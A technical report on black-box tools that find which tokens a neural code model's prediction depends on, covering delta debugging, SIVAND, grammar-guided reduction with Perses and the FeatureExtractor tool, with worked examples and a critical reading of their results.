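# Tools for Extracting the Key Input Features of Code Intelligence Models

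## Code models and what it means to find the features they use

A code intelligence model is a neural network that takes source code as input and either continues it or predicts a property of it, such as a name or the presence of a bug. These models are used in tools for code completion, code search and bug finding. They do not explain their predictions. A model that flags a function as vulnerable does not show which lines led to that prediction, and a person cannot easily find out by inspecting its millions of parameters. Since 2019, researchers have built tools that recover part of this information. These tools take a model, a program and a prediction, and return the tokens or syntactic structures in the program on which the prediction depends.

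### Four tasks

Researchers often test these tools on method-name prediction. The model receives the body of a method (a function that belongs to a class) and has to predict its name. Training data is plentiful because programmers have already named the methods in existing code. In *code2seq*, Alon, Levy and colleagues (2018) assembled a dataset of about 16 million methods from 9,500 Java projects on GitHub. They measured performance with F1, which combines precision and recall, here over the words in a name. Their model scored 59 out of 100, so a tool that explains its predictions will often be explaining a wrong name.

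*Learning to Represent Programs with Graphs* (Allamanis, Brockschmidt and Khademi, 2017) introduced the task of detecting variable misuse, a bug in which a programmer writes one variable but means another. Its model found a real case in RavenDB, an open-source C# project. A test there loaded two objects into the variables `clazz` and `first`, then checked twice that `clazz` was not null, when the second check should have named `first`. Both variables have the same type, so the code compiles. The model must choose, for one position in the file, among all the variables that would compile there. In a later version of the task, from *Neural Program Repair by Jointly Learning to Localize and Repair* (2019), the model predicts the bug's location and its repair together. Most of the bugs in the training data are artificial. In the dataset used in *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence through Program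 Simplification* (Rabin, Hellendoorn and Alipour, 2021), for example, each Python function appears once without a bug and again with up to three planted bugs. The faulty token is therefore known in advance, which is useful for studying explanations.

Researchers usually treat vulnerability detection as deciding whether a single function contains a security flaw. In *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024) surveyed 81 papers published in leading software engineering and security venues between 2020 and 2024, and found that 88% framed the problem this way.

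In code generation, a large language model takes a description in English or an unfinished program and writes code one token at a time. Rabin, Hussain and colleagues (2023), in *Study of Distractors in Neural Models of Code*, call such models generative, and call models that predict a property of a program discriminative. A discriminative model gives one label to explain, whereas a generated function of fifty tokens contains fifty predictions, each of which also depends on the tokens before it.

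### One method as tokens and as a tree

Rabin, Hussain and Alipour (2022) give a short Java method in *Syntax-Guided Program Reduction for Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models*. The method's name, here replaced by `f`, should be "swap".

```
void f(int a, int b) { int temp = a; a = b; b = temp; }
```

A token is the smallest unit that the language's lexer recognises, such as a keyword, name, operator or bracket. This method is a sequence of 24 tokens.

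```
void  f  (  int  a  ,  int  b  )  {  int  temp  =  a  ;
a  =  b  ;  b  =  temp  ;  }
```

The abstract syntax tree (AST) represents the grammatical structure of the same method. Its leaves, or terminals, hold names, types and values; the inner nodes, or nonterminals, stand for constructions such as a declaration or a loop. In slightly simplified form:

```
MethodDeclaration
├── void
├── f
├── Parameter:            int, a
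├── Parameter:            int, b
└── Block
    ├── VarDeclaration:   int, temp, a
    ├── Assign:           a, b
    └── Assign:           b, temp
```

Thirteen leaves remain, without the brackets, commas, semicolons and equals signs, because the tree's shape and node types now express what those symbols did. The choice between the two forms also determines what a tool can remove. A tool can delete one closing brace from a token sequence, but the result no longer parses, so a model that works on trees has no tree to make a prediction from.

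### How three models take in code

Code2vec, the model of Alon, Zilberstein and colleagues (2018), in *code2vec*, treats a method as an unordered collection of paths through its tree. Each path starts at one leaf, climbs to the lowest ancestor that it shares with another leaf, and descends to that leaf. For the statement `x = 7;` the path with its two end values is (x, NameExpr ↑ AssignExpr ↓ IntegerLiteralExpr, 7). The thirteen leaves of the swap method make 78 pairs and hence 78 possible paths, and longer methods have so many that the software caps them; the defaults, according to *On using distributed representations of source code* (2021), are a maximum length of 8 and a maximum width of 3. The network keeps a learned vector for every path and every end value, joins the three vectors of each triple and compresses them into one vector cᵢ. It then compares each cᵢ with a single learned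 attention vector g and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

αᵢ = exp(cᵢ · g) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ · g)

The weighted sum of all the cᵢ is the code vector, which summarizes the whole method. code2vec predicts the name whose stored vector best fits the code vector, so it can only produce names that occurred in its training data.

Code2seq uses the same kind of path but encodes it node by node with a recurrent network, so two paths that differ in one node, such as a `for` loop instead of a `do-while` loop, get similar vectors. Alon and colleagues illustrate this with two Java methods that count the occurrences of a character, one with each kind of loop. The methods have nearly identical tree paths even though their token sequences look different. During training, code2seq samples paths from each method (200 in the final models) and draws a new sample at every pass. It also splits names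 into parts, so `ArrayList` becomes "Array" and "List". A second network predicts the name one part at a time, so it can compose a name that no training example contained. It computes new attention weights over the paths for each part.

CodeBERT (Feng, Guo and colleagues, 2020) reads code as a sequence of tokens rather than as a tree. It is a transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, with 125 million parameters, and it was trained on functions in six programming languages. Its input is a marker token followed by English text, a separator and the code. Each layer recomputes every token's vector as a mixture of the vectors of all tokens, so by the last layer the vector for `temp` also reflects the statements around it. The network is first trained on two general exercises. In one, it restores masked tokens, which make up 15% of the total. In the other, simple language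 models put plausible substitutes into the code, and the network decides whether each token is original. Developers then fine-tune the network by training it further on labelled examples of one task. In code search, for instance, the answer is computed from the marker's final vector.

### What counts as a key feature

A key input feature is a token or syntactic structure in the input that a model's prediction depends on. A prediction can depend on a set of features in two senses. The set is sufficient if the model still predicts the same label after everything else is removed from the program. It is necessary if removing it from the full program changes the label. The two definitions can identify different parts of the same program.

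To illustrate the difference, suppose model A outputs "swap" if a method contains either the token `temp` or two parameters that exchange values. For the method above, `temp` is sufficient for this output, but deleting it changes nothing because the exchange of values can be recognised without that name. A tool that removes one feature at a time would therefore find no key features for model A, while a tool that looks for one small sufficient set would return `temp` and miss the exchange of values. Now suppose model B outputs "swap" only if a method contains both `temp` and two parameters of the same type. Each feature is then necessary, but neither is sufficient alone. Real networks may not behave like either model, and a program may have more than one minimal sufficient set.

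Both ideas have graded versions, which measure how far the model's output shifts rather than whether the label flips. All of them share the problem that a program with most of its tokens missing is out-of-distribution, or unlike anything in the training data, so how a model handles it may be a poor guide to how it handles ordinary code.

An extracted feature can look right without being one the model used. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, a paper on models of human language, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. If a tool highlights `temp` and the crossed assignments in the swap method, a programmer will find the explanation plausible, but it is faithful only if the model used those tokens. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random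 content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. The highlighting would help people make better decisions, because a sensible-looking explanation would signal a correct answer, even though every highlighted token would be arbitrary. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgement or human-made answer keys.

That rule is strict, and it matters for code because people may call an explanation good just because it points at the buggy line. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect that no method will be perfectly faithful, since an explanation simpler than the model must lose something. They ask researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness but leave open how to do so. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses their distinction and treats faithfulness as a matter of degree.

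Tools also differ in the access they need. A black-box tool only runs the model on chosen inputs and records the outputs. A white-box tool needs access to the network's parameters, its attention weights, or its gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the numbers that represent the input. *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (2022), a review of the corresponding tools for images, notes that methods that alter the input only require running the model, but that their results apply to the exact alteration made and may not hold for others. Rabin and colleagues favoured the black-box approach in 2021 partly because the average programmer cannot easily work with a network's parameters.

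The name "feature extractor" can be confusing because in machine learning it has long meant a program or network component that computes features of code for a model to train on. One example is the routine that lists the tree paths for code2vec, and Alon and colleagues mention "feature function" as another name for it. *On using distributed representations of source code* applies the same routine to C functions to prepare data for a vulnerability detector. These programs run before the model makes a prediction, whereas the tools in this report start from a finished prediction and try to identify what in the input produced it. *AutoFocus* (Bui, Yu and Jiang, 2019) is about explaining predictions, but it also uses "feature extractor" in the older sense, for the part of its network that computes a vector for each tree node.

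### Right answers for the wrong reason

Key features are useful mainly because test scores cannot reveal a shortcut, which is a surface pattern that predicts the label in the dataset but isn't the reason the label is right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers that recognise cows on grass but fail when the cow is on a beach, because they relied on the grass. The paper also gives a toy example in which a network had to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left corner and moons in the other two. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers changed the positions. A rule based on shape and a rule based on location get the same score as long as the test data comes from the same source as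 the training data.

Risse and colleagues examined functions from the most widely used vulnerability detection datasets. They found that, for more than 90% of these functions, nobody could tell from the function alone whether it was vulnerable. One function, for example, divides by a parameter called `num_splits` and crashes if that parameter is zero. Whether it is ever zero depends on the function's callers, which the dataset leaves out. Detectors still score well on this data. A simple classifier given only word counts, without the order or structure of the code, performed about as well as state-of-the-art detectors.

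Their experiment shows that the data contain a shortcut and that a classifier can score well by using it, but not that a given neural detector does so. Two classifiers can reach the same score in different ways, and the paper's wording on this point is sometimes stronger than its evidence. Finding out whether a particular model uses the shortcut requires examining what its predictions depend on.

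### From AutoFocus to generative models

Bui and colleagues' AutoFocus (2019) scores a program's statements by attention and compares the scores with the effect of deleting each statement. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers built tools that shrink a program for as long as the prediction stays the same. SIVAND (2021) uses a search procedure from software debugging, and in 2022 Rabin and colleagues made the search follow the language's grammar, the approach behind FeatureExtractor. *Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code* (2021) looks for edits that flip a prediction, and *Diet Code Is Healthy* (2022) simplifies programs before giving them to pre-trained models. In 2023 Rabin and colleagues studied "distractors", tokens whose removal leaves the label unchanged but noticeably raises or lowers the model's confidence in it.

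By then large language models were writing code, and *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (2023) calculated their attention in twelve ways. The tools of 2025 and 2026 concentrate on these generative models. They have to specify which part of a long output is the prediction to be explained, which the earlier tools did not need to do.

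## Shrinking a program while the prediction holds

SIVAND, a tool Rabin and colleagues published in 2021, deletes parts of a program as long as the model's prediction stays the same, then returns the remaining tokens as the key features. Programmers have used the search method behind it since about 2000 to find which part of an input makes a program crash.

### From crashes to predictions

In a typical case, the Mozilla web browser crashed when a user printed a certain web page with 896 lines of HTML. To find the cause by hand, a developer would delete some lines, print again, restore the lines if the crash had gone, and repeat. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, automated this with delta debugging, a search that deletes smaller and smaller chunks of an input while a chosen property holds. A manuscript version, Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing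 Input*, reports that 57 tests cut the page to one line, and that a further run on that line's characters left only the tag `<SELECT>`.

Cleve and Zeller (2000), in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, argued that only an experiment can prove the cause of a failure, because one has to remove a circumstance and see whether the failure disappears. The same reasoning applies to effects other than failures. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Probabilistic Delta Debugging*, describe delta debugging in general terms, as an algorithm that takes a list of elements and a property of that list and returns a shorter list that still has the property.

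In SIVAND the elements are the program's tokens, and the property is that the model predicts the same label as before. For a model M and a program p, the tool looks for a smaller program p′, made from p by deletion alone, such that

Prediction(M, p′) = Prediction(M, p).

The prediction does not have to be correct. Rabin and colleagues note that a group at IBM published the same idea for vulnerability detectors at the same time.

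Some tests in debugging end without a result, for example when a fragment of a C program does not compile. Code2vec and code2seq need a syntax tree, so they likewise return no result for code that does not parse, and SIVAND discards such candidates for these two models. Otherwise it treats the model as a black box. To attach a new model, a user must supply code that loads it, code that returns its prediction, and a parse check, according to the project's instructions as reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *sivand* page.

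### The ddmin algorithm

SIVAND uses ddmin, the minimizing form of delta debugging. It works as follows.

1. Split the program into n chunks of about equal size. At the start, n is 2.
2. Run the model on each chunk alone. If a chunk keeps the prediction, discard everything else and start again on that chunk with n = 2.
3. If no chunk does, run the model on each complement, which is the program with one chunk missing. If a complement keeps the prediction, delete the missing chunk for good and continue with n − 1 chunks, but never fewer than 2.
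4. If no complement does either, double n, up to the number of tokens, and split again.
5. If every chunk is already a single token, stop and return what is left.

Continuing with n − 1 chunks leaves the chunk size unchanged, so the search keeps removing pieces of the size that just worked instead of returning to halves.

Suppose a program has eight tokens and the model's prediction stays the same only if tokens 3 and 6 are both present. Dots mark deleted tokens, and the list omits combinations that the search has already tried.

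```
 1   1 2 3 4 . . . .   lost
 2   . . . . 5 6 7 8   lost   -> split into 4 chunks
 3   1 2 . . . . . .   lost
 4   . . 3 4 . . . .   lost
 5   . . . . 5 6 . .   lost
 6   . . . . . . 7 8   lost
 7   . . 3 4 5 6 7 8   kept   -> delete 1 and 2
 8   . . 3 4 . . 7 8   lost
 9   . . 3 4 5 6 . .   kept   -> delete 7 and 8
10   . . 3 . . . . .   lost
11   . . . 4 . . . .   lost
12   . . . . 5 . . .   lost
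13   . . . . . 6 . .   lost
14   . . . 4 5 6 . .   lost
15   . . 3 . 5 6 . .   kept   -> delete 4
16   . . 3 . . 6 . .   kept   -> delete 5, stop
```

After test 9 the remaining chunks are {3, 4} and {5, 6}. Both have already failed on their own, so the search moves to single tokens. It ends with tokens 3 and 6 after 16 runs of the model, whereas trying every subset would take 256.

The result is 1-minimal, which means that removing any single token loses the prediction. ddmin guarantees this because it stops only after trying to remove each remaining token and failing every time. The guarantee does not cover removing two or more tokens together. For example, a pair of brackets can survive because the program no longer parses if only one is removed, even though the model would make the same prediction without them.

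A 1-minimal result can be much larger than necessary. Zhang and colleagues give an eight-line Python program whose last line, `crash(c)`, triggers a crash. The line `c = 3` sets the variable, and six other lines then compute a new value for it. ddmin deletes `c = 3` and then stops, because the crash now depends on all seven remaining lines, even though `c = 3` and `crash(c)` alone would have been enough.

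ddmin also returns only one answer when several exist. Suppose the model in the eight-token example would also keep its prediction whenever token 8 is present. The search would then find in its second test that the right half of the program is enough, narrow that half down to token 8, and never report tokens 3 and 6. The Mozilla page contained several `SELECT` tags, and ddmin returned one of them. Zeller suggests running the search again on the rest of the input if one wants to find the other causes. With a model this would be easy to do, and it would show whether a prediction had more than one sufficient set behind it.

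In the worst case, ddmin needs m² + 3m tests for m tokens. This happens when every test fails until the chunks have shrunk to single tokens, which takes up to 4m tests, and then only the last complement succeeds on each pass, so the program loses one token per pass. These passes add 2(m − 1) + 2(m − 2) + … + 2 = m² − m tests. For a method of 76 tokens, about the average in the SIVAND study, the bound is 6,004 tests. In the best case, where a single token suffices and every fragment that contains it keeps the prediction, ddmin works as a binary search and needs about a dozen tests.

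Later variants of the search are faster. In the eight-token example, ddmin would make 34 tests instead of 16 if it did not store earlier results, and Zhang and colleagues found that repeated tests and fruitless tests of complements slow it down on tree-structured inputs. A variant called ProbDD avoids many of these tests by estimating how likely each element is to be needed, then deleting the group with the largest expected gain. On 76 benchmarks, it made 52% fewer tests than ddmin and took 27% less time, and its results were no larger overall. However, it does not guarantee 1-minimality. *WDD* (2024) explains that ProbDD's results are 1-minimal only if the elements can be deleted independently. This is rarely true of code, where a variable's definition can be deleted only after all its uses have been deleted. Plain ddmin is still used, and *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) applies it to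 the worked examples in a large language model's prompt.

### The onCreate example

Rabin and colleagues illustrate SIVAND with a method from an Android app, whose name code2vec predicts correctly as `onCreate`.

```
@Override
public void onCreate(Bundle savedInstanceState){
  super.onCreate(savedInstanceState);
  setContentView(R.layout.fragmentdetails);
}
```

A programmer could work out the name in more than one way. The call `super.onCreate` suggests that the method overrides one of the same name in its parent class. Someone who knows Android would also recognise `setContentView`, which puts a layout on the screen and is usually called in `onCreate`. To see which of these clues code2vec relies on, the researchers set SIVAND to delete single characters instead of whole tokens. The score is the probability that the model assigns to `onCreate`.

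| Step | Remaining code | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the full method | 1.0 |
| 7 | `void onCreate(Bundle savceState) { super.onCreate(snceState); setContentView(s); }` | 1.0 |
| 10 | `void onCreate(Bu savate) { s.onCreate(snceState); setContentView(s); }` | 0.99 |
| 15 | `void onCreate(Bu savate) { s.onCreate(snte);(s); }` | 0.62 |
| 18 | `id onCreate(Bu save) { s.onCreate(snte);; }` | 0.46 |
| 27 | `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate(e); }` | 0.86 |
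| 29 | `d onCreate(u ve){s.onCreate();}` | 0.79 |

The `onCreate` in the header is the name to be predicted, so the call is the only clue left in the body. By step 10, `super` has shrunk to `s` and the score has barely changed, so the model can predict the name without the inheritance relation and, in the end, without the Android call too.

The score fluctuates during the search before ending at 0.79. It falls to 0.46 as the search removes the last of `setContentView`, then climbs back to 0.86 as it removes more text. Rabin and colleagues think the score may fall because the code becomes increasingly irregular. The search continues at 0.46 because SIVAND requires only that the model's top prediction stay the same, and it is still `onCreate`.

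### Four models on two tasks

For the main experiment, Rabin and colleagues trained code2vec and code2seq to predict method names on Java-Large, the Java dataset from the code2seq paper. They trained two other models to find variable misuse in Py150, a collection of 150,000 Python files. One was a recurrent neural network (RNN), which processes tokens in order and mostly uses nearby ones, and the other was a six-layer transformer. None of the four was especially accurate. Code2vec had an F1 score of 38 out of 100, well below code2seq's. A preprint of the study, *Understanding Neural Code Intelligence Models Through Program Simplification* (2021), reports that the RNN got both the location and the repair right in 52% of cases and the transformer in 66%.

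The main results come from correct predictions only. The researchers drew 1,000 methods for method naming and, for variable misuse, 1,000 functions with a bug and 1,000 without one. The two models for each task received the same programs, from which SIVAND deleted whole tokens.

| Model | Mean reduction | Range | Candidates tried | Candidates that kept the prediction | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
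| code2vec | 62.39% | 15–98% | 351 | 34 | 106 s |
| code2seq | 61.22% | 11–97% | 355 | 34 | 59 s |
| RNN | 93.61% | 29–100% | 237 | 31 | 3.7 s |
| transformer | 89.43% | 20–100% | 241 | 30 | 3.0 s |

These percentages count only the tokens that the task allows SIVAND to remove, so they do not show that the variable-misuse models ignore nine tenths of every function. A variable-misuse model predicts the locations of variables, so SIVAND has to keep every occurrence of a variable in the program. Suppose a function has 80 tokens, of which 30 are variables. Removing 94% of the other 50 leaves about 33 tokens, or 41% of the function. The reduced programs in the study had between a fifth and a half of their original tokens.

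For method naming, the grammar limits how far a program can shrink because it must still parse, and the researchers say this makes the smallest possible program hard to determine. The 62% and the 94% therefore don't have comparable denominators, and the table is not evidence that code2vec uses more of a program than the RNN does. The comparison is fairer within variable misuse. The RNN needed only a few tokens besides the variables, however long the function was, while the transformer kept about 5% of the removable tokens in longer functions.

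The variable-misuse averages are also hard to interpret because they cover 2,000 functions per model, half of which appear to be bug-free. The right answer for these is "no bug", which a model may give for almost any fragment that contains nothing suspicious. SIVAND can then delete everything it is allowed to delete, and what remains explains very little. Separate averages for the buggy functions would be more informative.

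For code2vec, only 37 of the 351 candidates parsed, and 34 of those 37 kept the prediction. Code2seq's figures are almost the same. So when SIVAND failed to delete something from a Java method, the parser was nearly always the reason. A bracket or a type may remain in the reduced program only because Java requires it, so "1-minimal" has a weaker meaning here than in the eight-token example. The figures also imply that a successful deletion removed only a token or two on average, because deleting a large chunk of Java rarely leaves a valid method.

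The parser also accounts for most of the difference in running time between Java and Python. For every Java candidate, SIVAND must rebuild the text, parse it and extract the tree paths before the model can run. Most Java methods took less than four minutes on a single graphics card, and most Python functions took less than ten seconds. That is fast enough to investigate individual predictions, but probably too slow to explain each one while a programmer types.

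Rabin and colleagues also reduced programs on which the models were wrong, about 500 for each method-naming model and 1,000 for each variable-misuse model. In the variable-misuse cases, the model had chosen the wrong location but the right repair. SIVAND now had to preserve the mistake. Averaged over all models, programs shrank by 64.8% when the prediction was wrong and 62.9% when it was right. These two figures can't be on the same scale as the table, whose four means average about 77%, and the researchers don't explain the difference. If the two are at least comparable with each other, the amount of code a prediction needs is a poor indicator of whether it is right, and a tool could not use it to warn a programmer about a doubtful prediction.

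### Deleting characters instead of tokens

When SIVAND deleted single characters instead of tokens, it removed another 10 to 20% of the characters in the method-naming programs, because it could shorten names as well as delete them. This search takes much longer. The onCreate method has 27 tokens but more than 130 characters, which raises the worst-case bound from 810 tests to over 17,000. The researchers ran this version on about 500 methods instead of 1,000.

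Deleting individual characters gives a shorter result that is easier to read and can separate the useful part of a long name from the rest, but the result is also further from real code. A truncated name such as `savceState` is unlikely to have occurred in training, and code2vec stores one vector for each name it knows, so cutting a few letters from a name may have the same effect as replacing it with an unknown word. If so, the trace doesn't show whether the model responded to the removal or to the substitution.

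The explanation can change with the unit that the search deletes. Code2vec correctly names one of the study's methods `main`. When the search deletes nodes of the syntax tree, it ends with `void f(String args) {}`, which suggests that the signature and the parameter name `args` were enough. When it deletes characters, it keeps a call to a method named `Main` in the body. Rabin and colleagues call the two results complementary. The results are also a real example of one prediction with two different sufficient sets.

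### Shortcuts and diffuse features

Rabin and colleagues conclude that the four models take shortcuts, relying on a few simple syntactic patterns and hardly at all on whether the function as a whole is complete and well formed. They point out that the models' confidence scores usually stayed high throughout the reduction. For code2vec and code2seq in particular, the score was often still high for the final program, even though deleting one more token would have changed the prediction.

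Their example for variable misuse is a Python function that should open the file called `name` but instead passes the variable `mtime`, which gets its value only on the next line. The RNN's reduced program keeps nearly all of the faulty call, as `file(self._path(mtime)`. The transformer's version loses `_path` but keeps the later assignment `mtime = file`. SIVAND was not allowed to delete the variables, so the evidence comes from the other tokens. These suggest that the RNN relied on the text around the error, while the transformer relied on the fact that the variable receives a value after its use. A programmer might mention either one, and the researchers accept that such patterns are meaningful. However, they worry that the models could do without nearly everything else, which should make them easy to mislead with small changes to the code. They suggest that training one model on many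 tasks might force it to use more of the program, but they did not test this.

The results support part of this conclusion by showing that a small fragment is often enough for the prediction. They don't show whether the model also used the rest when it had the whole program, because the fragments may not be necessary and are far out-of-distribution. Rabin and colleagues are careful about this in the `onCreate` example, where they write that the model did not need the Android features even if it detected them, but their general statements about indifference go further. It would help to give code2vec ordinary methods that call `onCreate` but have other names. If it predicted the name `onCreate` for all of them, the case for a shortcut would be much stronger.

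Overly permissive tests also cause problems in debugging. When Zeller counted any crash as the failure, the smallest input that crashed FLEX, a program that generates lexers, had 2,121 characters, but it caused a different failure from the original. When he required the crash to happen at the same point in the program, with the same functions active, the smallest input had 6,749 characters. SIVAND's test is similarly permissive because it compares only the label. A stricter version could require the score to stay above some threshold, and would presumably leave larger programs.

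The researchers acknowledge a limit that a stricter test would not remove. SIVAND extracts parts of the input, but users must work out what those parts have in common. The researchers expect this to work when a prediction depends on a few separate features, though they add that only a user study could confirm that the reduced programs are informative. The method fails when the feature is spread over the whole program. If a model predicted bugs from the number of lines, for instance, SIVAND could remove little, and no particular remaining token would explain the prediction.

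FLEX, for example, crashed on any sufficiently long run of characters without a line break. ddmin cut one random input of a million characters to 2,122 in 494 tests, then needed more than 10,000 further tests to remove one more character. The remaining 2,121 characters were arbitrary, so a developer looking at them would have had to guess that only their number mattered.

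## Reduction that follows the grammar, and the FeatureExtractor tool

SIVAND treats a program as a flat list of tokens, so most of the candidates it produces are not valid programs. In the 2021 experiment, only about a tenth of its Java candidates parsed. *Extracting Label-specific Key Input Features for Neural Code Intelligence Models* (Rabin, 2022) compares delta debugging with Perses, a program reducer that deletes only what the language's grammar allows. Again, about a tenth of the candidates from delta debugging parsed, while every candidate from Perses did.

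An invalid candidate takes less compute than a valid one because it fails at the parser and the model never runs, but the compute still adds up over hundreds of candidates. Invalid candidates also affect the result, since a token search can leave in code that the model does not need because it cannot remove that code in one piece.

### Pruning the parse tree

Rabin gives a Java method that code2seq correctly names `main`. The name in the header is again replaced by `f`.

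```
public static void f(String[] args) {
  System.setProperty(…, …);
  Main.main(args);
}
```

The dots stand for two arguments, a constant from a class called `Constants` and a file path in quotation marks. With them, the method has about 30 tokens. If delta debugging splits them in half, the cut falls in the middle of the call to `setProperty`, and neither half parses. To remove that statement in one go, the search would need a chunk that starts at `System` and ends at the semicolon, and chunks of equal size rarely line up with statements. Deleting whole tokens, it ended with this:

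```
void f(String[]args) { (""); (args); }
```

A Java compiler would reject `("");` and `(args);` as statements, but the parse check accepted them. The search could not shorten them because removing any one token from `("");` leaves code that does not parse.

Perses avoids this by working on the parse tree, which, unlike the AST shown earlier, keeps the brackets and semicolons. Sun and colleagues published it in 2018 as a general tool for reducing programs. In simplified form, the tree for the method above looks like this:

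```
method
├── public                       may go
├── static                       may go
├── void                         must stay
├── f                            must stay
├── ( parameters )               brackets must stay
│   └── String [] args           may go, and so may [] alone
└── { body }                     braces must stay
    ├── System.setProperty(…);   may go
    └── Main.main(args);         may go
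```

As Rabin and colleagues describe it, Perses first normalizes the grammar to make explicit which parts are optional, and parses the program into a tree. For each node the grammar allows it to remove, Perses deletes the node and everything below it, then tests whether the chosen property still holds. If not, it restores them. Since one deletion can make another possible, Perses keeps going through the tree until a full pass removes nothing.

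For the example, this reduction ends with `void f(String args) { }`. It takes five deletions: `public`, `static`, the array brackets and the two statements. The result has 8 tokens, compared with 18 for the token search.

Rabin and colleagues call such a result 1-tree-minimal, which means that deleting any single remaining node would either break the grammar or change the prediction. Like 1-minimality, this guarantee covers only one deletion at a time, so their claim that any further attempt to reduce the program would fail is too strong.

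The smaller result is also better evidence. In the token version, `args` had to stay in `(args);` whatever the model predicted, because `();` does not parse. In the Perses version, the parameter `String args` is a single node, and Java allows methods without parameters, so Perses must have tried to delete it. It kept the parameter because deleting it changed the prediction.

### Adding the model to the loop

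SIVAND-Perses, the method in the 2022 paper, uses Perses with the same property as SIVAND, an unchanged label.

```
y = model(P)                  record the original label
R = P
repeat
    R' = R without one node   chosen by Perses, always valid
    if model(R') = y
        R = R'                keep the deletion
    otherwise
        leave R as it is and try another node
until no node of R can go
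return R
```

Rabin and colleagues compared grammar-guided reduction with delta debugging on code2vec and code2seq, using methods from the Java-Large test set. They drew 100 methods with one of the ten most frequent names, 100 with rare names, 100 with fewer than ten lines, and 50 with around 100 lines.

| | Delta debugging | Perses |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates that parse | about 10% | 100% |
| Steps, frequent, rare and short methods | about 20 | about 5 |
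| Steps, long methods | over 50 | about 5 |
| Time, frequent, rare and short methods | under 2 minutes | about 30 seconds less |
| Time, long methods | about 17 minutes | about 8 minutes |

On average, Perses removed 20% more tokens in 70% fewer steps and about half the time. The difference in tokens removed was largest for long methods (around 30%) and smallest for methods with rare names (around 5%). This is expected, because long methods contain more whole statements and blocks that Perses can remove at once.

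The step counts probably cover only successful reductions, not every run of the model. In 2021, delta debugging tried about 350 candidates per method and kept about 34, so a figure of 20 steps is too low to include rejected candidates. Perses makes fewer successful reductions because each removes more code. The paper does not report how many candidates Perses tries and rejects, which would be more useful for estimating how much computation it needs.

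The times also exclude loading the model. In this implementation, Perses loads the model again at every step, while delta debugging loads it once at the start, so Rabin and colleagues left out loading time to make the comparison fair. This is reasonable for comparing two search methods, but someone who runs the software has to wait for the loading too. If a model took ten seconds to load and the search tried 50 candidates, loading would add more than eight minutes, which is as long as the whole reduction of a long method takes. This is an engineering problem, since a program could keep the model in memory between tests, and the researchers said they were working on it.

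Delta debugging sometimes got stuck when several subsets of a program preserved the model's prediction, so the researchers used a timer to stop the current step and move on. Interrupting the search may leave more tokens than necessary, which would exaggerate the advantage of Perses. The paper doesn't report how often the timer stopped a step.

### FeatureExtractor as software

Rabin and Alipour presented this approach as a tool called FeatureExtractor in the journal *Software Impacts* in December 2022. The code for the comparison is in the CI-DD-Perses repository on Rabin's GitHub account, and the researchers archived version 1.0 on Zenodo in June 2022 as *Artifact for Article (CI-DD-Perses)*. A copy of the repository, UH-SERG's *CI-DD-Perses*, has separate folders for the delta debugging code, the Perses code, and a sample program and model. Its data folders contain the reduced programs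 for code2vec and code2seq and spreadsheets summarising all experiments. Nearly all of the code is in Python. The project also links to a runnable version of FeatureExtractor on Code Ocean, a site that hosts research code together with the environment it needs.

A user supplies a trained model and a set of programs, and chooses one of the two reduction methods. Delta debugging deletes tokens or characters and needs a separate check that each candidate is valid. Perses deletes tree nodes without needing that check, but it requires a grammar for the programming language. The main output of either method is the reduced program.

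The older SIVAND repository, which contains only delta debugging, documents its output in more detail. According to the instructions on Ecosyste.ms, each row of its summary files records the program before and after reduction, the model's score and loss for both versions, and the time taken. Each row also records how many candidates the search tried, how many were valid, and how many left the model's prediction unchanged. For some experiments, the rows also list the tree nodes with the highest attention weights and how many of them remained after the reduction.

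The 2022 experiments cover two models, code2vec and code2seq, and one task, naming Java methods. SIVAND's repository adds the RNN and the transformer for variable misuse in Python. Using another model requires the same connecting code as in SIVAND, and the routine that reads a method from a file has to suit the language. The artifact includes instructions for this. Because the approach treats the model as a black box, it would also work for a model on someone else's server, though every candidate would then require a request.

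FeatureExtractor does not appear to be under active development. The Zenodo archive dates from 2022, and the SIVAND repository had not changed for more than three years when Ecosyste.ms indexed it. Its delta debugging code began in Python 2, and the researchers adapted it to Python 3.7, which stopped receiving security updates in 2023. Anyone applying the tool to a current model should probably treat it as a reference implementation and expect to rewrite the part that connects to the model.

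### From single programs to labels

A reduced program explains one prediction. To find out what a model relies on for a label in general, Rabin and colleagues reduced many programs with the same predicted label and looked for tokens that recurred. They used correctly predicted methods with the ten most frequent names in the test set: `equals`, `main`, `setUp`, `onCreate`, `toString`, `run`, `hashCode`, `init`, `execute` and `get`.

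Every token that occurs in at least one reduced program for a label is a candidate. A candidate t is a label-specific key feature of label y if

(reduced programs for y that contain t) / (all reduced programs for y) ≥ 0.5.

The researchers call the remaining candidates sparse features and regard them as specific to individual programs. The paper's lists include the following, with the most frequent token first.

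| Label | Model | Delta debugging | Perses |
|---|---|---|---|
| `main` | code2vec | args, void, String, Exception, throws | void, String, args, System, Exception |
| `main` | code2seq | args, void, String, Exception, throws | void, String, args |
| `equals` | code2vec | if, boolean, Object, o, obj, other, instanceof, Stock | boolean, Object, return, o, obj |
| `equals` | code2seq | if, boolean, Object, obj, other, o, instanceof, Stock | boolean, Object, Override, o, obj |
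| `hashCode` | code2vec | int, hashCode, 0, result, null | int, Override, result, final, prime |
| `hashCode` | code2seq | int, hashCode, result, 0, null | int, result, Override, prime |
| `setUp` | code2seq | void, throws, Exception, setUp | void |
| `init` | code2seq | void | void |
| `get` | code2seq | none | none |

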